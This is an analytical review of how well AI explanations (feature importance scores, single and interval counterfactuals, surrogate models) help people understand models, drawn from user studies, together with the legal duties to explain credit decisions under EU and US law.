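*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) summarises a 2021 study in which van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations in a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative helped people to identify the feature that had decided the advice. People who saw these rules also reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw no explanation did. But they were no better at predicting what the app would advise, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

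Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 127 people and a mock app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's verdict after each one. One group saw only the verdict, such as that John was over the limit. Another group also saw a cause, such as that he was over the limit because he drank four units. A third group saw a counterfactual, such as that he would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without verdicts or explanations. The results for both rounds together, with satisfaction and trust each being the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5, were:

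| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Verdict and cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict and counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |

Counterfactuals raised people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with the verdict alone, a statistically significant difference. The difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and causal explanations was not significant. But people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more when they received counterfactuals.

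A stated cause resembles the top entry in a list of feature importance scores, since it names the feature that mattered but gives no alternative value. The experiment therefore roughly compares what people can learn from a score with what they can learn from a counterfactual. People liked the explanation more when it included an alternative value, but this didn't reliably help them make predictions.

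Wang and colleagues compared feature importance scores with single counterfactuals. According to *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), both kinds of explanation improved measured understanding by similar amounts when the model predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Neither improved it when the model predicted the type of forest on a piece of land, although counterfactuals made people feel that they understood the model better.

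Later experiments with the drink-driving app found a similar mismatch. A group of 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causes, but predicted the app's decisions equally well after either. The experimenters then asked another 173 people whether they themselves would be prepared to drive. Those who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app more often. This is useful if the app is right, but people can agree with an app because they trust it, without knowing how it makes its decisions.

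Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, gives another reason to distinguish agreement from understanding. Dai ran 13 experiments with 2,756 people, though only two tested how well people understood a mock app. In those two, explanations of how things could have turned out differently in the past were as effective, for both understanding and satisfaction, as explanations of how they could turn out differently in future. In five other experiments, on risky choices, people given a counterfactual explanation switched from the choice that most people make to an unusual one that an AI system had proposed. So a counterfactual can change what people do, whether or not they could predict what the system would propose next.

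### A correct map without a rule

When people fail to predict a model from its feature importance scores, the problem may be the people or the scores. Experimenters usually can't tell which, because they don't know how accurately the scores describe the model. Colin and colleagues, for instance, taught people about image classifiers with saliency maps from several methods. They found no clear link between how well the maps did on standard tests of faithfulness and how well people predicted the classifiers. But the maps also differed in how complicated they looked, which may have affected the result.

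Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing the model. They drew random wiggly curves and added either a peak or a valley somewhere along each one. An imaginary AI labelled a curve A if it had an added peak and B if it had an added valley. A heatmap, drawn to look like feature importance scores, highlighted part of the curve. For some participants, the highlighting covered exactly the stretch with the added peak or valley. For others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that stretch.

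The 200 participants, all with university degrees, practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's label after each guess. They then predicted the labels of 20 more curves, with heatmaps but no feedback, and described the pattern they thought the AI was using:

| Heatmap on the right stretch | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
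| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from heatmaps that were 70% correct. The experiment was too small to show whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real.

Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. In that group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than chance. Baer and colleagues can't say why. One likely reason is that the heatmap showed where the AI was looking but not what it was looking for, since a peak and a valley were highlighted in the same way. Participants had to find the rule for themselves. This fits Buijsman's view that pointing to important features is only a first step. (A SHAP score would have had a sign as well, which could have given away the label of the curve on the screen but not the rule for the next one.)

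People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% agreed, respectively, although nobody in either group got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. People's ratings were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly unrelated to it otherwise. Someone who receives SHAP scores from a bank can't check how correct they are, so she can't tell whether her own sense of understanding is reliable.

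### One alternative value or a range

A counterfactual normally gives one alternative value for each feature that it changes. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead. In one of the explanations that VanNostrand and colleagues tested, the single version tells a refused applicant that an income of $854 would be part of a successful application, while the interval version allows any income from $412 to $1,013. If x′ is the altered application in the single version, the two kinds of explanation state:

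single: f(x′) = approve

interval: f(x) = approve for every x in B

where B is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The single version gives one fact about the model, and the interval version gives a small rule. This goes some way towards the generalisation that Buijsman asks for, since an applicant who wonders about $900 can look it up instead of guessing.

The rule holds only inside the box, so it doesn't cover an income of $1,100. An applicant might wrongly conclude that the lender would refuse her at that income. The rule also requires every feature to stay within its limits at once, so it doesn't show whether she could make up for a lower income by asking for a smaller loan.

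To test whether ranges help, VanNostrand and colleagues asked 252 people to imagine that a lender had refused their loan applications. The lender used a random forest whose four features were the incomes of the applicant and a co-applicant and the size and length of the loan. About half of the participants received single counterfactuals, and the rest received ranges. They answered 12 questions of three kinds: which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved, whether the lender would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly. Some explanations recommended unexpected changes so that participants couldn't rely on common sense about loans.

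People given intervals answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people given single counterfactuals. The interval group also felt that they understood more (18.3 out of 25, against 13.5) and made more confident predictions. Unlike in the drink-driving experiments, people who felt that they understood more tended to score higher. Whether the explanations appeared as a table, as sentences or as marks on a number line made no clear difference to the scores.

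The participants' accounts of their reasoning fit this result. Of the 125 people given single counterfactuals, 45 said they had judged an application by whether it was close or similar to the one in the explanation. This method is sensible but can fail, because an application can be very close to an approved one and still be on the wrong side of the model's threshold. People given intervals tended to check each figure against its limits.

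However, the explanation stayed on the screen during the questions, and the researchers had created the possible answers by changing applications so that they either matched the explanation or didn't. People who were given intervals could therefore answer many questions by comparing numbers. This is a realistic test for an applicant who has a letter from the bank in front of her and wants to know whether her next application will succeed, but it doesn't show that she has learned how the lender treats other applicants.

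Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested both. They recruited 236 people online and assigned each of them to one of four groups: no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The model was a random forest that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The counterfactuals showed what would have made its estimate €50,000 lower. The experiment had three parts:

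1. In 20 trials, people saw a house, the model's estimate and their group's explanation, and then guessed the true price.
2. In 20 trials, they saw only a new house and guessed both its true price and the model's estimate. The answers and the explanation came afterwards.
3. In 30 trials, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves, with a better chance of winning a gift card if the estimates were accurate.

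In the first part, people who received intervals made errors that were 0.164 lower on a standardised scale than those of people without explanations. Errors were 0.123 lower with single counterfactuals and 0.097 lower with SHAP scores, but only the difference for intervals was statistically significant. In the third part, only the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared in the trials where the researchers hid three of the ten features.

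Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but their results don't support so strong a claim, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. An effect that just passes a significance test can be close in size to one that just fails it, as 0.164 and 0.123 are.

The first part is also a doubtful measure of how well people understood the model. It asked people for the true price while showing them the model's estimate, so they could do well by copying it. The interval group relied on the model more in the third part and may have done so in the first. Only the second part asked people to predict the model's estimates, and there the four groups did not differ significantly. People given scores or counterfactuals were not significantly better than people given no explanations, even after 20 explained examples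 and more explanations along the way.

Intervals therefore seem to help with questions they answer directly. There is no evidence yet that they help people predict a model's output for a different house or applicant, which would require a rule covering more than one small box.

### More counterfactuals, and control over them

Showing people several counterfactuals is another way to give them more of the rule. VanNostrand and colleagues report that Bove and colleagues found that people who saw several counterfactuals for a loan application scored higher on measured understanding, and felt they understood more, than people who saw only one. This supports the idea that counterfactual explanations fall short because one counterfactual is too few.

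If several counterfactual explanations are better than one, people might learn even more by choosing which to see. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. The model was a random forest trained on artificial data with five features, named A to E so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Only A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other.

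Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases, and each click gave them ten counterfactuals for the selected case. In one group, the search for counterfactuals always used the same settings. In another, the computer varied the settings at random, making some features more likely to change and excluding others. In the third, participants controlled these settings with sliders. Afterwards, all participants had to say which features affected the outcome, predict the outcomes of new cases, and choose the change that would reverse an outcome.

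| Settings | Measured understanding (of 10) | Felt understanding (of 7) | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.73 | 4.27 | 9.3 |
| Varied by the computer | 7.67 | 3.52 | 7.9 |
| Chosen by the participant | 7.43 | 3.05 | 12.8 |

The people with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they learned no more, found the task more frustrating and felt they understood less. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, people's common tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system. But the two groups scored about the same, so it's equally possible that the sliders made people underestimate what they knew.

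Participants scored well, considering that they did not know what the features were when they started. Every group received a large supply of counterfactuals and no group went without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether that supply led to the high scores. The model was also simple enough to study in half an hour, and a bank's model with 30 features would be a much harder test.

### Why the results differ

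People's predictions depend partly on what they already know about the subject. In the experiment with 177 people and the drink-driving app, half of the participants used a version with the same cases and formula but relabelled features, so that the app seemed to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle. Units of alcohol became pH, for example, and drinking time became exposure time. People predicted 66% of the decisions about drivers correctly but only 56% of the decisions about chemicals.

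The extra success evidently came from what people already knew about alcohol. In a further experiment with 184 people, the experimenters reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that it declared drunk drivers sober and sober drivers drunk. After 16 such examples, people correctly predicted only 42% of its decisions about drivers, which is worse than guessing, and 52% of its decisions about chemicals. They had evidently relied on their knowledge of alcohol rather than on the examples. Applicants may do the same with lenders. Someone who assumes that more income and more savings always help will predict most lending models fairly well with no explanation, but will be wrong about an unusual one, such as that of the emergency lender that distrusts people who are well off in every respect.

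The shape of the model also affects which form of explanation helps most. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, note that earlier studies disagree about whether weights or rules are easier to use. They gave 340 people a surrogate model of a neural network as a list of weights, a decision tree, or both. One network predicted the quality of wines and another predicted whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had a roughly linear effect, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where the effect was not linear. A study that uses only one data set could therefore favour either form.

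Each of these weights is the same for every wine, so people can multiply and add to get an approximate prediction for a bottle they have never seen. Unlike these weights, a SHAP score applies to only one output, and it doesn't give the weight by itself. Success with a list of weights is therefore no evidence that people could do the same with SHAP scores.

The findings about trees are relevant to Páez's proposal to explain models with small surrogates. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people could use a tree while looking at it but had trouble remembering it, which made their predictions significantly less accurate. People who were given weights did not have this problem. A surrogate tree may therefore be more useful to a doctor who has it on the screen than to a patient who hears about it once.

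Experimenters also use different tasks to test understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people both to predict the network's output and to change one feature so that the output would reverse, and people did worse at the second task. Dai likewise found that accuracy depended on whether people had to reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes. A refused loan applicant has the harder task of working back from an approval to a change that would produce it.

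The comparison group also affects the result. Warren and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation and found a small gain in prediction, while Röber and colleagues made the same comparison and found none. VanNostrand and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they compared two kinds of explanation, so their result is compatible with single counterfactuals helping a little, having no effect or even doing harm.

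### Analysis: what a prediction test can miss

People can predict a model's decisions well even when they misunderstand how it makes them. Of the 23 people who did best with perfect heatmaps, nine described the wrong pattern and two described no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that some of them may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. But a false belief can also produce correct answers. For example, someone who predicts a bank's decisions with the one-question income tree is wrong only about people with low incomes and high savings. If those people make up 5% of the test cases, she will get 95% right.

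People can also score poorly with a true explanation. The perfect heatmaps were true, but most people who received them got fewer than 16 of the 20 curves right. A low score shows only that these people couldn't use the explanation in the time they had, which was under half an hour in most of these experiments. It doesn't show that the explanation is false, and it doesn't settle the dispute between Páez and Erasmus and colleagues over whether an explanation that nobody can follow is still an explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues hold.

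Experimenters can detect some false beliefs by choosing test cases for which the true explanation and likely false ones imply different decisions, such as applicants with low incomes and high savings. Other false beliefs imply the correct decision in every case. The Old Boys' Club Bank makes the same decisions as a bank that checks women's credit before rejecting them, so a woman with bad credit who believed the bank checked credit first could predict every decision correctly and still be wrong about why it rejected her.

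## Use in lending and the law

Wachter and colleagues list three aims of an explanation for someone refused a loan: to understand why the lender reached its decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a different result. They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic, so a lender could use counterfactuals to serve all three without disclosing its model.

A single true counterfactual can fail all three aims. An imaginary lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for every year in the applicant's current job, and it lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant earns £40,000, and the lender has recorded that she has been in her job for five years. She gets 50 points, and the lender tells her in a letter that an income of £50,000 would have been enough.

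The letter doesn't mention her job, so she understands very little about how the lender decides and can't predict that it would also refuse her brother, who earns £50,000 but started work last month.

Suppose the records are wrong and she has been in her job for ten years. With the correct figure, she would have scored 60 points and got the loan. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the entries the lender used, but the letter lists only her income, which is correct. SHAP scores could mislead her further. If the average applicant earns £45,000 and has three years in the job, her scores are −5 for income and +4 for length of employment. Because her length of employment counted in her favour, she is unlikely to check that entry for mistakes.

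If she instead takes the letter as advice and finds a new job at £50,000, her years in the job drop to zero. She has 50 points again, and the lender refuses her a second time.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that a counterfactual may single out data that are correct and that the applicant can't change, even if she could have other data amended. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals. A second counterfactual, that ten years in her job would have been enough, would expose the error, and the lender could produce it without disclosing how the model works. The points rule itself would help even more, because the applicant could combine it with her own knowledge that a new job would reset her years.

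### When a true counterfactual is bad advice

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) examines how counterfactuals are turned into advice. In its example, as in Beckers's, a lender requires an applicant's salary plus five times their savings to reach $225,000, and people save 30% of their salary, so a pay rise also increases their savings.

Karimi and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of a rise for one person. Their applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the calculation has three steps:

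1. Work out what the savings rule leaves unexplained. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance came from elsewhere.
2. Set her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that salary affects, and keep the $2,500. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A salary rise of $10,000 is enough, whereas a counterfactual that changed only her salary would require a rise of $25,000.

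That advice would work, though it would waste her effort, but other advice fails completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that acts on a counterfactual by moving its rice paddy to a higher altitude. The temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield may not improve. The applicant who changed jobs had the same problem, and Karimi and colleagues mention that a better-paid job can change income and length of employment at the same time.

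They prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the promised input only if none of those features affects any other. Advice can still work without this guarantee. For example, someone who raised her salary to $100,000 would still get the loan, but with a larger balance than the counterfactual described. To match it exactly, she would have to save none of the extra pay, which would be pointless.

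Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x after A) ≠ h(x)

Here A is a set of actions, "x after A" is the person's features once the actions have had their effects, and h is the model's decision. Searching over actions also works better than searching over inputs for features that people can influence but not set, such as a credit score. It looks for actions that would raise the score, whereas a search over inputs might return only a higher score as the recommendation.

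The causal method was tested on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Among 50 people whom the models had classified as risky, advice taken from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the causal method's advice for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

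The causal method can't do worse than counterfactuals in this comparison, because it minimises the same measure of effort that the comparison uses and can choose any action that counterfactuals recommend. Its causal equations were also linear regressions fitted to the data. The percentages therefore show only how much causal knowledge would help if those equations were right, and no borrower tried out the advice.

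Lenders rarely have such equations. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reports a method that succeeds with high probability for someone who knows only which features affect which. A lender that knows nothing about household finances therefore can't safely tell people how to satisfy its formula. The lender may also replace the model before they reapply. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that failed advice wastes people's time and effort and may expose the lender to legal liability.

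### The European right to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but in February 2025 the EU's highest court held that it does contain one.

In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court found that this information didn't enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

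"Equal weighting" resembles a bare list of feature importance scores. It shows how much each item counted relative to the others, but not how the company used the items or what the result would have been with different data.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

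The Court also discussed counterfactuals, without using the term. It said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This partly supports Wachter and colleagues' proposal. However, the Court left the decision to the Austrian judges, and a single counterfactual about income wouldn't show an applicant that the lender had also used the length of her employment. The phrase "the extent to which" suggests something closer to a range, or to several counterfactuals. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had also asked for the ranges within which different data about CK would have received the same value.

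SHAP scores would probably not be enough by themselves. They could help show which data mattered, but they don't show how much a change in the data would have altered the result, and they don't describe a procedure.

An account of the procedure comes closest to what the Court requires, but it must describe the procedure "actually applied". A surrogate model that reached the same decisions in a different way would describe a procedure that the lender hadn't applied. A complete description is also ruled out as too long, so lenders have to simplify without saying anything false. Even a short account of the procedure would show the woman whom the Old Boys' Club Bank rejected that the bank never looked at her credit record, which no set of counterfactuals about her inputs could reveal.

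Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial service providers that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer must concern the individual's own case. It said companies could also provide information about the effect of different data, and it warned that breaches can lead to fines.

The judgment also matters for contesting decisions. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. If that information included a working model, the authority could change the entry for Alex's race and run the model again, whatever distance measure his bank had chosen. However, the Court didn't say that companies must hand over a working model.

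The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not apply when a lender's staff make a real decision of their own.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

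Unlike the right that CK relied on, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A loan officer may have read the model's output, weighed it against other documents and refused the loan. A list of scores wouldn't show the applicant how much the officer relied on the model. Nor would a counterfactual about the model, because the officer might have refused the loan even if the model's output had been different. Scores or counterfactuals could contribute to the "main elements", but the lender would also have to describe its procedure, including people's role in the decision.

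The date the right takes effect is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that a package of amendments delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in one of the delayed sections. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

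The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Applicants whose loans a lender refuses by automated decision would therefore mostly rely on the GDPR.

### The American duty to give reasons

US law requires less. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. But according to the regulation's official commentary, it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

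The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons in a points system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, and it may take that average either from all applicants or from those who only just passed. In a system that adds up points, the applicant's points minus the average are exactly the interventional SHAP score, β (x − μ). The commentary therefore allows two reference distributions, and they can produce different reasons. Here are some invented figures for a lender with a pass mark of 57:

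| | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| **Savings** | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| **Total** | 40 | 65 | 57 |

Compared with the average of all applicants, the applicant is 15 points short on savings and 10 on income, so savings come first. Income comes first if she is compared with people who just passed, because she is 15 points short of them on income and only 2 on savings. Both methods are acceptable. But if the letter put savings first and she raised her savings to the average of all applicants, she would have 55 points and the lender would still refuse her.

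A lender can satisfy this duty with a feature importance score, at least in a simple points system, without giving the applicant any usable advice. The lender doesn't have to give a counterfactual, and the nearest one might not be enough, because it can leave out a principal reason. A general account of the lender's procedure wouldn't be enough either, unless it also stated the reasons in her case.

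It is harder to say what makes a reason "principal" when the model is complex. It could be the factor that lowered the model's output most, or a factor without which the lender would have approved the application. In the veterans' charity example, a feature with one of the largest scores appeared in none of the counterfactual explanations, so the two definitions can lead lenders to give different reasons in their letters.

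The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued two circulars about such models, but neither settles that question. In the 2022 circular, quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB said that lenders can't excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the other, described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), it said that lenders may not pick a reason from its sample checklist unless that reason accurately and specifically describes why they refused credit.

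The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the regulator's interpretation but left the Act and the regulation in place. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes only to parts other than the requirement to give specific reasons. American lenders must therefore still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the two circulars that applied this duty to opaque models.

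### The Apple Card and inputs that stand in for others

Some applicants want to contest a decision because they suspect discrimination based on a feature that may not be on the application form. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. Cickovic and Serafino say that feature importance methods struggle to explain such an outcome because these methods rely on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold.

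New York's financial regulator later examined the records of nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The case is a good example of a suspicion of bias that feature importance scores can't settle, but the bias wasn't proven.

Correlated inputs distort the scores, as the mathematical analysis showed, but even perfect scores would present a difficulty. Suppose a card issuer sets limits at £1,000 for every year of credit history in the applicant's own name. A husband and wife share all their money, but he has 12 years of history and she has 4. If the average is 8 years, the interventional scores for credit history are +£4,000 for him and −£4,000 for her. These scores describe the model correctly, as does the counterfactual that she would have had the same limit as her husband if she had 12 years of history.

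Neither explanation mentions gender, because it isn't one of the model's features. As with sex in the census data, if gender were added, a conditional score could show that it helps to predict the limits, but not whether the issuer has a good reason to use credit history, such as a higher repayment rate among people with long histories.

Finding out whether women do worse under this rule requires comparing the limits of many women and men. Wachter and colleagues similarly say that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. They add that even a counterfactual that changes someone's race doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes allows a justification.

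Regulators are still concerned about such inputs. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. But American applicants may find such patterns harder to challenge than before, because the CFPB's 2026 amendments also affect disparate impact liability, which covers neutral rules that disadvantage one group.

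### How practitioners use the scores

A lender has to choose an explanation method before it can explain a decision to an applicant. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied this choice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between explanations, compared six methods on four data sets, and asked data scientists how they would resolve conflicts between methods. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb to choose between them.

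This is good evidence that a feature can end up in an explanation because of somebody's habits, but it doesn't show which method is right. Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, as interventional and conditional SHAP scores do. They can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so a data scientist who keeps whatever most methods have in common may still be wrong about the model.

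Explanations can also affect how well people supervise a model. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw general feature importance information predicted a model's outputs more accurately but were worse at detecting its mistakes. If loan officers respond the same way, showing them scores could weaken the human check that a lender relies on. However, the participants were not loan officers and had no customers to answer to.

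Neither study shows how often refusal letters give misleading reasons. To measure that, researchers would need a sample of real letters and access to the models used for those decisions, so that they could change the entries cited in each letter and see whether the decision changes.
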